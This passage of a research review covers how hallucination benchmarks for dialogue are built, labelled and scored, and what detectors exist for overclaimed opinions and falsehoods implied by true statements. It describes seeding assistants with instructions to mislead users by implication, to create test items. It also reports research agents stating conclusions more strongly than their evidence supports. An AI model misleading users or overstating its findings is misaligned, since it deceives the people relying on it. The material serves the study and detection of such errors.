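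In a dialogue where the system speaks eight times, the forks begin at its first, third, fifth and seventh turns. At each of these turns they introduced four types of error, illustrated here with simplified versions of their examples. The user has asked to book an apartment viewing and given the name Mark, and the correct next step is to ask which apartment.

| Type of error | What the system does instead | Example |
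|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | Follows the steps of another task | Starts a search for apartments and asks about budget |
| Wrong choice of step | Skips, repeats or reorders steps | Announces that the viewing is booked |
| Replaced goal | Pursues a different aim | Suggests co-living |
| Conflicting constraint | Serves a second aim that gets in the way | Asks Mark to confirm the name again |

Each original has 16 forks, so the benchmark contains 2,134 × 17 = 36,278 dialogues.

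A model may ignore an instruction to behave badly, so Burdisso and colleagues had 30 people check 428 of the conversations. When annotators were told which instruction the system had received, they confirmed the behaviour in 91% of forks. To check whether people were just finding what they were told to look for, the researchers also paired some sound dialogues with foil instructions that the system had never received. Annotators reported the behaviour in only 8% of these.

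Annotators also placed the start of the error within one turn of the true fork in 77% of cases. They rated how well each dialogue followed the procedure before they knew how it was made. For the three error types that break the workflow, ratings averaged 14 out of 100 for the earliest forks and 58 for the latest, compared with 94 for sound dialogues.

Forking can introduce accidental differences between dialogues, such as in length. Forked dialogues averaged 21.2 turns and sound ones 15.5, so a detector might have succeeded by counting turns. Burdisso and colleagues tested this and found that length alone poorly predicted how early a dialogue had forked.

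The detectors they tested wouldn't transfer to the two forms. The simplest ones group turns by function, learn from sound dialogues which functions usually follow which, and flag unlikely transitions. These caught 93% to 95% of forks but also flagged 12% to 16% of sound dialogues. At Harbor, misleading and sound answers both follow the user's question as usual, so the order of turns doesn't distinguish them.

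### Forking towards an opinion or an implication

DialFork checks each conversation against a chart of steps. Its method could be adapted to produce the two forms, but each scenario would need a set of records to check against. Researchers could then insert an instruction at the turn where the user asks about knee surgery. To produce an opinion stated as fact, the instruction might be to call Harbor the leading clinic without qualification, although the records contain no ranking. To produce a falsehood by implication, it might be to use only true statements but leave the user believing that Harbor did knee operations last year.

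Evenly spaced fork points would no longer work, because an implicature depends on what the user has just asked. The instruction should also apply to only one reply. In DialFork it lasts for the rest of the conversation, and an assistant that keeps trying to mislead might soon lie outright. Copying the text of the opening turns would be safer than replaying them with the same seed, which can still cause small rewordings. These didn't matter for procedures but could change what a later remark implies.

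An implied falsehood must also meet some logical conditions. Let *R* be the records, *a* the reply and *q* the false conclusion, here "Harbor did knee operations last year". Then

$$R \models a \qquad a \not\models q \qquad R \models \neg q$$

In a test of implied falsehood, the records must support everything in the reply, the reply must not state or entail the false conclusion, and the records must contradict that conclusion. DialFork did not need the first condition because it tests procedure. If the system says a viewing is booked when it has booked nothing, that false statement doesn't affect a test of procedure. In a test of implied falsehood, however, a detector could flag the statement and be wrongly credited with detecting a false implication.

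A reply can meet all three conditions without misleading anyone, as "Harbor Clinic is on Mill Street" does. So the researchers would have to show readers either the forked reply or the original, without the records, and ask, "Did Harbor do any knee operations last year?" The fork works only if many more people answer yes after reading the forked reply. The original serves the same purpose as the foil instructions in DialFork. For an opinion, they would ask readers whether the reply presents Harbor's standing as established or as somebody's view.

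As an inexpensive first check, the researchers could give a language model each version of the reply, again without the records, and ask it the same questions. People would still have to confirm the result, because Arai and Ren found that models can read more into a remark than people do.

### A matched set for Harbor Clinic

With any of the four methods, a sound dialogue and a hallucinated one may differ in many ways. FaithDial pairs original replies with edited ones, but an edit can also change the subject or length, which a detector could use to tell the two apart. Matched pairs for testing opinion stated as fact and falsehood by implication should differ as little as possible apart from the feature under test.

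Harbor needs two versions of its records. In one, the clinic did 200 knee operations last year without a death, and one patient called it the leading clinic for knees in a review. In the other, it did no knee operations. The test of opinions should use the first version, because even an honest report of the review suggests that Harbor treats knees. If the records showed no knee operations, both wordings could mislead, and the pair would no longer test opinion alone.

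| Version | Reply | Knee operations on record | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked opinion | One patient's review calls it the leading clinic for knees. | 200 | Pass |
| Unmarked opinion | It is the leading clinic for knees. | 200 | Flag |
| Misleading truth | It had no deaths from knee surgery last year. | 0 | Flag |
| Implication cancelled | It had no deaths from knee surgery last year, but then it did no knee operations. | 0 | Pass |

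A detector's two verdicts on a pair suggest what went wrong.

| Verdicts | Likely error with the opinions | Likely error with the truths |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both | It treats a report of someone's view as a claim that the view is correct. | It distrusts any remark about deaths, even with the correction. |
| Passes both | It exempts opinions, or doesn't notice that the attribution is missing. | It checks only the literal words. |
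| Flags only the sound reply | It treats the attribution as evasive. | It takes the correction for a contradiction. |

The detector should get credit only if it judges both replies in a pair correctly. A detector that flags every reply judges half of the replies correctly but gets no pairs right. One that flags each reply at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

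The pairs still contain clues that a detector could exploit. The reply with the cancelled implication is longer, so the set needs a misleading reply of similar length, such as "It had no deaths from knee surgery last year, and it is on Mill Street." A detector might also pass any reply that contains an attribution. A test reply such as "Experts call it the leading clinic for knees" would expose this, since the records mention no experts.

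Changing the records while keeping the reply the same is a stricter test. "It had no deaths from knee surgery last year" is misleading if Harbor did no knee operations and useful if it did 200. "The leading clinic for knees" gains support if the records include a respected ranking with Harbor at the top. A judge model that sees only the conversation can't get both versions right except by luck, because the wording is identical. A detector that compares only the literal sentence with the records will handle the change to the ranking but not the change in the number of operations, because both versions of the records support the sentence about deaths.

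## How test dialogues are labelled and detectors scored

Annotators have to decide the correct verdict for each reply in the matched pairs for Harbor Clinic. If a reply gives a false date, they can look up the right one, but they have nothing to check against when judging "It is the leading clinic for knees" or what a remark about deaths would lead a patient to believe. They need a standard for how much evidence praise requires and for what a listener would reasonably conclude, and any detector's score depends on that standard.

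### Factual and cognitive statements

*CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the statements in a dialogue into factual statements, which restate the context given to the model, and cognitive statements, which apply, explain or evaluate it. The invented examples below assume that Harbor's records show 200 knee operations last year and no deaths.

| Statement | Kind | What an annotator has to decide |
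|---|---|---|
| Harbor did 200 knee operations last year. | Factual | Do the records list 200? |
| Harbor could operate on your knee. | Cognitive (applies) | Is this user's case like the ones Harbor treats? |
| Nobody died because the surgeons are careful. | Cognitive (explains) | Could something else account for the zero? |
| Harbor is a safe choice for knee surgery. | Cognitive (evaluates) | How safe is safe enough, and compared with what? |

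For cognitive statements, Tang and colleagues use tiers of faithfulness modelled on how courts assess evidence. Courts often rule on conclusions that nobody observed directly, and the standard of proof depends on the type of case. In many countries a civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Tiers suit the Harbor examples better than a yes-or-no label. The 200 operations are strong evidence that Harbor has experience with knees. The absence of deaths is weak evidence that its surgeons are careful, because deaths from knee surgery are rare and an average clinic might also have had none. Neither fact is evidence that Harbor is safer than its competitors. But most detectors return a yes or no, so someone still has to choose the tier below which a statement counts as a hallucination.

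According to the human labels in CogniBench, the models of the time hallucinated in 13.9% of factual statements, which restate the context, and 64.8% of cognitive statements, which go beyond it. The share of cognitive statements also rose over a dialogue, from 15% to 50%. If both hallucination rates stayed constant, that shift would raise the overall rate from about 22% of statements to 39%.

These categories cover only part of the problem. Cognitive statements include opinions stated as fact, but also explanations and applications that evidence can sometimes establish. The records support the factual statement about deaths at Harbor, so an annotator using this scheme has no reason to mark it.

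Labelling by hand is slow, so Tang and colleagues also built an automatic labeller and used it to produce a larger dataset, CogniBench-L. Judged against human labels, the labeller's errors were more often missed hallucinations than false alarms. CogniBench-L therefore probably contains some hallucinations labelled as sound, and a detector trained on it could learn to miss similar ones.

### Did the detectors miss cases or raise false alarms?

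*CogniBench* reports in its introduction that detectors' F1 fell by 31% on cognitive statements, but its detailed results vary by detector. F1 fell sharply for a detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset and for FAVA, Mishra and colleagues' detector. It was flat for Tasksource, an entailment classifier, and rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from the same model.

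F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, so the two columns below are hard to compare. The last row is calculated by assuming that the test statements had the overall hallucination rates of 13.9% and 64.8%.

| Detector | F1, factual | F1, cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 45.3 | 11.2 |
| FAVA | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 46.8 | 66.0 |
| Flag every statement | 24.4 | 78.6 |

GPT-4 has a higher F1 on cognitive statements than on factual ones, but this is not evidence that it judges cognitive statements better. A detector that flagged every statement would get a higher F1 than GPT-4 on cognitive statements. On factual statements, GPT-4 scores well above such a detector.

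Tang and colleagues give precision and recall only for their own labeller, so they don't show directly which errors the other detectors made. However, F1 and the hallucination rate together limit what the recall could have been. If *F* is F1 and *a* is the number of false alarms per actual hallucination, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F\,(1 + a)}{2 - F}$$

At a hallucination rate of 64.8%, only 35.2% of statements are sound and can be wrongly flagged, so *a* can't exceed 35.2 / 64.8, or about 0.54. If the assumption about the rates holds, the RAGTruth detector's recall on cognitive statements is between 6% and 9%, and FAVA's is between 3% and 4%, so both missed more than 90% of the hallucinations. GPT-4's recall could be anywhere from 49% to 76%, so we can't tell whether its main problem was misses or false alarms.

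*HalluDetect* (2025) found the opposite error in dialogues with legal chatbots. It compared its own detector with LettuceDetect and HHEM2.1, which were designed for single questions and answers. The table converts the published precision and recall into counts per 100 hallucinations.

| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM2.1 | 98 | 2 | 254 |
| LettuceDetect | 97 | 3 | 220 |
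| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | 94 | 6 | 79 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 81 | 19 | 67 |

The existing detectors often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines". *HalluDetect* filters out such remarks before it gives a verdict, so its advantage over them depends partly on these remarks being labelled harmless. Under the strict policy, which labels any opinion missing from the source as unsupported, some of these false alarms would have counted as correct detections.

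Some detectors pass opinions as factual, while others flag far too much. The labels partly determine which of these counts as an error.

### The same answers under two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues used two prompts to have judge models check whether the reference supported each answer and whether the answer was factually correct. Under the factual correctness prompt, the judges were to flag only contradictions and false specific details. For comparison, one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and another independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.808.

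The table covers the 300 answers that Mistral-7B wrote. The human annotator found 153 hallucinated and 147 sound.

| Judge | Prompt | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support from the reference | 144 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 40 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support from the reference | 28 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 24 | 20 |
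| Llama-3-8B | Support from the reference | 65 | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factual correctness | 2 | 117 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinations. A detector that flagged every answer would be right 99% of the time on a benchmark that used those labels, but 51% of the time against the human labels.

The judge wrongly flagged sound answers mostly because the models added details that the short reference answers don't contain. When Valjakka and colleagues removed these details, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also found that the second prompt's greater detail didn't explain why it worked better. A longer version of the first prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a shorter version of the second did no worse.

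A clearer definition doesn't help every judge. When given one, Llama-3-8B went from flagging many sound answers to missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations, although it had applied the same rule correctly in simple test cases. Methods that don't use a prompt have a definition of hallucination built in. An entailment classifier that required support from the reference made almost nothing but false alarms, while ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, mostly missed hallucinations.

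The prompt about factual correctness is the better choice for quiz answers but a poor one for opinions at Harbor. "It is the leading clinic for knees" contains no date, name or number to check, and it contradicts the records only if "leading" means busiest, so a judge that follows this prompt should pass it. A judge that follows the prompt about support would flag it, along with "I like the staff". Neither prompt covers how firmly a sentence is worded, so a benchmark for opinion stated as fact needs a third definition that does.

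High agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are using the right definition. Valjakka and colleagues make this point about support and correctness, and it also applies to implied falsehood. Two annotators who check only the literal words would agree perfectly that the sentence about deaths is true, and both would miss what it falsely implies.

### Questionable and benign hallucinations

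Annotators may also need labels between "sound" and "hallucinated". For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked passages in summaries by ten models. They used "unwanted" for clear, harmful hallucinations and "questionable" for cases where the label may depend on whom you ask. They used "benign" for clear additions that readers find acceptable or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them.

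These labels record annotators' disagreement without resolving it. Agreement was 0.748 for summaries that were either fully consistent with the source or contained an unwanted hallucination. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases were grouped with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate category. Even these figures date from after the annotators met to resolve their differences, though they could keep their own labels. When they first worked alone, agreement was as low as zero in places.

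Which model looks best also depends on how unclear cases are treated. The table shows the share of each model's summaries counted as hallucinated under three rules, along with the model's rank among the ten.

| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
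| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to joint seventh because it added a lot of material that annotators found acceptable. Each model had only about 60 summaries, so small gaps could be chance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21-point rise between the last two columns is large.

Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable cases as hallucinations when they scored detectors. GPT-4-Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had chosen summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so low scores were likely and are little guide to how detectors perform on ordinary summaries.

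Newer methods do much better on the same material. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), GPT-4o scored 79.5% with a method called FaithJudge, up from 56.3% with the simple prompt that Bao and colleagues used, and o3-mini scored 84.0%.

FaithBench tests summaries, and dialogue probably has more questionable cases, because people disagree about superlatives and about what a remark suggests. A benchmark can preserve that disagreement by using the share of readers who were misled as the label. If 17 of 20 readers conclude from a reply that Harbor operates on knees, the label is 0.85. The benchmark can then grade a detector by the squared difference between its output and the label. A detector that gives 0.9 has an error of 0.0025, and one that gives 0.1 has an error of 0.5625. If a remark misled 10 of 20 readers, a detector has the lowest error when it gives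 0.5 instead of a firm yes or no.

### Annotators who trust the chatbot

A friendly, fluent reply may influence annotators as it influences users. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who searched for information with a chatbot. A warmer style made people agree more with its incorrect answers. They kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked its answers and others never did.

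*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports similar evidence from a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". But someone may trust a chatbot in general and still doubt one answer, so the result on agreement with incorrect answers is more direct evidence that readers miss errors in fluent dialogue. Neither study tested trained annotators, who have instructions to look for errors.

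When annotators label implied falsehoods, such trust helps them recognise what a reply suggests, because most users also assume that the assistant is being cooperative. But it can bias their judgement of whether the suggestion is false. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the work between two groups. The first reads the dialogue without the records and writes down what it now believes about Harbor. The second checks those beliefs against the records and marks which are false, without seeing the reply, so the reply's tone can't influence its decisions.

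### Wrong labels in the answer key

Even with a good procedure, some labels will be wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, argue that existing benchmarks don't let researchers test how detectors perform when labels contain realistic errors. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, covers answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. Along with carefully checked human labels, it includes three sets of "noisy" labels, which contain deliberate errors. The chance of an error depends on the item, as it does with human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases.

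Chen and colleagues found that label noise made detection worse. They also found that a basic judge model was competitive with more elaborate detectors, though all the detectors had considerable room to improve.

Labelling errors that depend on the item are a particular danger for implied falsehood, because annotators are most likely to overlook the subtlest cases. Suppose a test set contains 100 implied falsehoods, and annotators notice the 60 obvious ones but label the other 40 sound. One detector flags all 100 and nothing else, while another flags only the 60. Scored against these labels, the first detector has 40 false positives and the second has a perfect score.

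| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Finds the obvious 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If annotators miss 40 subtle falsehoods, a detector that catches them can score lower than one that doesn't, because the benchmark counts those 40 as false alarms. A detector trained on these labels would also learn to miss subtle falsehoods. Researchers can find such labelling errors by having someone recheck a sample of each detector's apparent false alarms against the relevant records.

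### A score describes a detector and a benchmark together

Scores from different benchmarks often look comparable when they aren't. Belikova and Rykov express this in a formula for the score of detector *d* on benchmark *B*:

$$S(d; B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,E,\,\ell) \sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell}, \ell)\right]$$

Each item in a benchmark's test set *D*<sub>B</sub> consists of an input *x*, a reply *y*, the evidence *E* and a label *ℓ*. The evaluator converts the detector's output into a label $\hat{\ell}$ of the same form as *ℓ*, and the metric *μ*<sub>B</sub> compares the two. The detector's score is the average of *μ*<sub>B</sub> over all items. The items, labels and metric are all part of the benchmark, so changing any of them can change the score of the same detector.

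The conversion matters most when annotators mark stretches of text. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, names or sentences and on the metric used with it.

In the Harbor opinion, one annotator might mark the whole sentence "It is the leading clinic for knees." and another only the word "leading". Exact F1 gives credit only when the detector's mark and the annotator's have identical boundaries. Character F1 measures how much the marked text overlaps. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives full credit if the detector's mark lies inside the annotator's.

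| Annotator marks | Detector marks | Exact F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | "leading" | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "leading" | Whole sentence | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

In both rows the annotator and the detector object to the same opinion, though their marks differ. Such differences are common between human annotators too. Belikova and Rykov examined Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps the marks of several annotators for each text. In 22.3% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's. They then scored one annotator's marks against the other annotators' combined marks. In 376 cases where the marks fell inside that combination, the average score was 0.03 by exact F1, 0.61 by character F1 and 1.00 by Span Coverage F1.

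Span Coverage F1 is lenient about marks that are narrower than the annotator's, but not about marks that extend beyond them, so it is easy to exploit. A detector that marks a single character inside each annotated stretch scores 1.00. Anyone who uses it should also report an overlap measure.

When a sentence implies something false, annotators may disagree about which words to mark, and no choice of metric solves this. None of the words in "It had no deaths from knee surgery last year" is false, so one annotator might mark the whole sentence and another might mark nothing. It makes more sense to store the false conclusion, "Harbor did knee operations last year", and check whether the detector identifies it.

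### Scoring by type

The mix of errors in a benchmark can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 replies, half of them sound. The 500 hallucinated ones are mostly asserted falsehoods, as in most existing datasets. A detector with 25 false alarms gets these invented results:

| Type | Hallucinated replies | Hits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted falsehood | 460 | 437 | 95% |
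| Opinion stated as fact | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Implied falsehood | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 500 | 446 | 89% |

The detector misses all ten implied falsehoods but still scores well, with a precision of 94.7% and an F1 of 91.9%. Its developers would have little reason to fix this, because catching all ten would raise F1 only to 93.0%.

On a benchmark with 100 hallucinated replies of each type, the same detector would catch 125 out of 300, a recall of 42%. Overall recall depends on the mix of types, so neither 89% nor 42% is the detector's true recall. The average of the recalls for the three types is also 42%, and it doesn't depend on the mix. But it treats the types as equally important, which they may not be to a clinic's patients, so the separate recalls are more informative than any average.

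Even when recall is calculated separately for each group, it is uncertain if the group is small. A detector that catches none of ten implied falsehoods could still have a true recall of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it catches none of 100, the upper limit falls to 3%. A benchmark therefore needs far more implied falsehoods than a random sample of conversations would contain.

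Recall for each type of hallucination has to be read alongside the false alarms for that type. The 25 false alarms in the example don't belong to any row of the table, because a sound reply has no type of hallucination. Matched pairs solve this by giving each type its own sound replies. If the detector flags 9 of 30 unmarked opinions and also 9 of 30 marked ones, its 30% recall doesn't show any ability to tell them apart.

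A detector that returns one verdict per reply can also get credit for an error it missed. If a reply contains both a wrong phone number and an opinion stated as fact, such as "the leading clinic for knees", the detector may flag the reply only because of the phone number and still get credit for the opinion. To prevent this, each test reply should contain only one error, or the detector should have to identify the words that overclaim or the false conclusion a user would draw.

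## Detectors built to catch opinion and implication

A detector that checks claims one at a time needs two extra steps to catch the errors in the Harbor reply. The first compares the wording of each statement with the strength of the evidence for it, which should flag "It is the leading clinic for knees". The second writes out what a listener would conclude from the reply, so the detector can check "Harbor did knee operations last year" against the records. Researchers have built versions of both steps, but mostly for research papers, long reports and politics.

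### Checking wording against evidence

Measuring how certain a sentence sounds isn't enough to detect overclaims. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that overclaims have no dedicated metric and uses certainty as a substitute, with a program that scores how confident each sentence's wording is from 1 to 6. But "It is on Mill Street" and "It is the leading clinic for knees" sound equally confident, and only checking them against the records shows that the second is unjustified.

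*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers with evidence from the rest of each paper. Language models found the relevant evidence for 10,641 claims and scored each claim from 0, where the evidence fully supports the wording, to 1, where the claim is clearly overstated. A graded score suits the problem because, as James and colleagues point out, a paper's evidence rarely contradicts its claims outright. Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and the agreement between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.62.

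Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, apply a similar idea to AI systems that read many documents and write a report. They use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their detector, SmoothScore, works as follows:

1. It extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping their confidence, scope and qualifications.
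2. A "support agent" searches the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and a "skeptic agent" searches for anything that limits or contradicts it.
3. It groups the evidence by topic, so that findings about the same part of a conclusion appear together.
4. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

The first step avoids a mistake that the CAAFC detector made when it deleted "some" and "might" from a harmless remark. The skeptic agent would be less useful at Harbor, because it has to quote a passage that counts against the claim, and records without a ranking contain no such passage.

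On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are probably too high, because a human annotator gave 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high.

Singha Roy and colleagues also tested whether systems could correct their own wording. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the documents it cited and relied on search results for the rest. The table shows the share of its conclusions that scored 3 or higher under four conditions.

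| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Scored 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 61% |
| Web search and instructions to match its wording to the evidence | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 51% |
| Full text and the instructions | 25% |

Instructions to hedge work best when the model can see the evidence. At Harbor, that means giving the assistant the full records as well as telling it not to overclaim.

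### TRACER and half-true political claims

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) introduces TRACER, which is designed to detect claims that are accurate but leave out something important. The paper describes half-truth detection as a new task, although *Beware of deception* (2023) had already trained a model to label political claims true, half-true or false. TRACER's contribution is to write out what a claim implies and look for omitted evidence that undermines that implication.

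It is an addition to an existing fact-checker, and it mainly re-examines claims that the fact-checker has called true. Applied to the sentence about deaths at Harbor, it would work like this:

1. **Align the evidence.** A classifier sorts the relevant records into those the claim presents and those it leaves out. The zero deaths are presented, and the zero operations are hidden.
2. **Infer the intent.** A language model writes out the message that the claim conveys, such as "Harbor is a safe place for knee surgery."
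3. **Find the assumptions.** A model lists what else must be true for that message to hold, including "Harbor did knee operations last year."
4. **Test each assumption.** A model judges whether the message becomes less likely if the assumption is false. If so, TRACER keeps the assumption and looks for hidden evidence that supports or contradicts it.
5. **Reassess the claim.** A model reads the original verdict alongside this evidence and chooses a new label.

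Tang and colleagues define "intent" as the conclusion that the claim is likely to convey to a reader. This doesn't require a motive, so the method could also apply to an assistant that merely repeats a database field. The fourth step, which they call "causality analysis", consists of asking a language model whether a probability would rise, fall or stay the same, which is less rigorous than the name suggests.

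One example in the TRACER paper is the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, so the original fact-checker labelled it true. TRACER inferred the implication that Obama's policies were to blame, found evidence that rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the label to half-true.

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset of 14,994 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They counted PolitiFact's "Mostly True" and "Half-True" ratings as half-true. The test set has 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 406 are half-true, 1,501 false and 93 true. They added TRACER to HiSS, a fact-checker that splits a claim into parts and checks each one, and to a simpler one that prompts a model to reason step by step. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for half-true claims.

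| Method | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 154 | 252 | 133 | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 271 | 135 | 219 | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 259 | 147 | 317 | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 322 | 84 | 342 | 60.2 |
| Label every claim half-true | 406 | 0 | 1,594 | 33.7 |

TRACER raised HiSS's F1 by 16.1 points. With TRACER, HiSS found 117 more half-truths but also produced 86 more false alarms. Four other fact-checkers did worse than either version with TRACER. Three of them, QACheck, Flan-T5 and ProgramFC, had F1 scores of 33.6, 33.7 and 10.0, no better than labelling every claim half-true.

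However, HiSS with TRACER still missed a third of the half-truths, and 45% of its half-true labels were wrong. It also remained poor at recognising true and complete claims, on which its F1 rose from 44.7 to 46.6. This is a bigger problem for dialogue than for PolitiFact, because fewer than 5% of the test claims were true, whereas most of what a good assistant says should be true and complete.

The researchers also tested what each part of TRACER adds to HiSS. The last column averages F1 over true, half-true and false claims.

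| Version | F1, half-true | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS alone | 44.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds the inferred intent | 50.9 | 64.7 |
| Also adds assumptions | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Also tests each assumption | 60.5 | 65.7 |

Listing assumptions without testing them gave the best score on half-truths but lowered the average score because it caused more false positives. The fourth step removed many of these false positives and only slightly lowered the score on half-truths.

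TRACER drew its evidence from PolitiFact articles, in which journalists had already gathered the relevant facts. A dialogue detector may not have such a source. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only political claims and that a claim may be vague or convey several messages.

### RCMN and what readers conclude

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had examined, many of them from politicians and social media. The dataset records how each message misleads, what a reader is likely to conclude from it and what the evidence warrants. For example, one post gave accurate figures for poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Readers were likely to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it, but the post gave too little information about the pandemic and temporary relief programmes to support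 that conclusion.

Yi gave each message to five models with some context, such as the speaker, date and event, but without the fact-check or its evidence. The models had to choose the main way the message misled or answer "not misleading". The table shows F1 for Claude Fable 5, which did best overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Label | Messages | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 509 | 0.567 | 0.578 |
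| Exaggeration | 468 | 0.586 | 0.647 |
| Omission | 361 | 0.276 | 0.463 |
| Fabrication | 330 | 0.521 | 0.634 |
| Wrong context | 230 | 0.350 | 0.508 |
| Wrong attribution | 154 | 0.199 | 0.414 |
| Not misleading | 63 | 0.179 | 0.393 |

Exaggeration often shows in the wording, but an omitted fact isn't in the message, and the models were given no other evidence in which to find it. A model could also score low on omission despite detecting a problem, because each message has only one correct label. For example, a model that labeled the poverty post an unsupported inference would have lost credit.

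The scores for "not misleading" are harder to interpret because Yi doesn't report precision and recall. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.179 could mean that it recognised only about 6 of the 63 sound messages and never passed a misleading one, or that it recognised all 63 but also passed about 580 misleading ones. Yi suggests that the limited context can make a message look suspicious, so models may be flagging sound messages as misleading, but the dataset has too few sound messages to test this well.

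The models did much better at writing out what a reader would conclude. The share of answers that fully matched the meaning of the reference answer ranged from 84% (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 97% (Claude Fable 5). This is encouraging for detectors, which could have a model write the conclusion and then check it against records that the models in this test didn't have.

The result doesn't show what real readers believed, though, because nobody surveyed them. A language model drafted the reference answers and people checked them. The context also revealed some of the answers. In one example, a governor posts that credit card debt has passed $1 trillion, and the context included the fact that the governor was criticising Biden's economic policies at the time.

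### FECT and interpretive claims about conversations

*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to dialogue, though it tests claims about conversations rather than an assistant's own replies. Its purpose is to check AI-written summaries of customer calls, which often interpret what happened. For example, an AI system might write "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage" when the customer never gave this reason but mentioned a particular dentist just before changing plans.

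Their method has three parts:

- **Decompose** the claim into small pieces, such as "customer", "chose", "plan" and "specific dentist coverage".
- **Decouple** concrete words from interpretive ones. A concrete word like "plan" needs an explicit mention in the conversation, while implicit evidence is enough for "chose".
- **Detach** the relation between the pieces and check it separately. Here, the question is whether the dentist was the reason for the choice.

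If the method were applied to Harbor, it would separate "clinic" from "leading" and find no evidence for "leading". It would still pass the sentence about deaths, because it uses what a conversation implies as evidence for a claim but doesn't check what the claim itself implies.

Of the benchmark's 410 claims about invented customer calls, 65 are non-factual. Shin and colleagues tested 17 models with a basic prompt and with one that sets out the three parts. The counts below are calculated from the average precision and recall of two models when they also had to explain their reasoning.

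| Model and prompt | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, basic | 46 | 19 | 3 | 0.80 |
| o1, three-part | 54 | 11 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, basic | 60 | 5 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, three-part | 60 | 5 | 38 | 0.73 |

The detailed prompt helped o1 find more errors, but with Claude Sonnet 3.7 it doubled the false alarms without finding more errors. The researchers had adjusted the prompt only for o1, so a version written for Claude might have done better.

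All these scores exclude claims on which annotators couldn't agree. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.28 without guidelines to 0.58 with them, and reached 0.82 only after the team removed those claims, whose table entries total 84. In one case, annotators disagreed about whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing card was frustrated. A detector of implied falsehood would have to make many judgements of this kind.

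### Teaching models to recognise implied meaning

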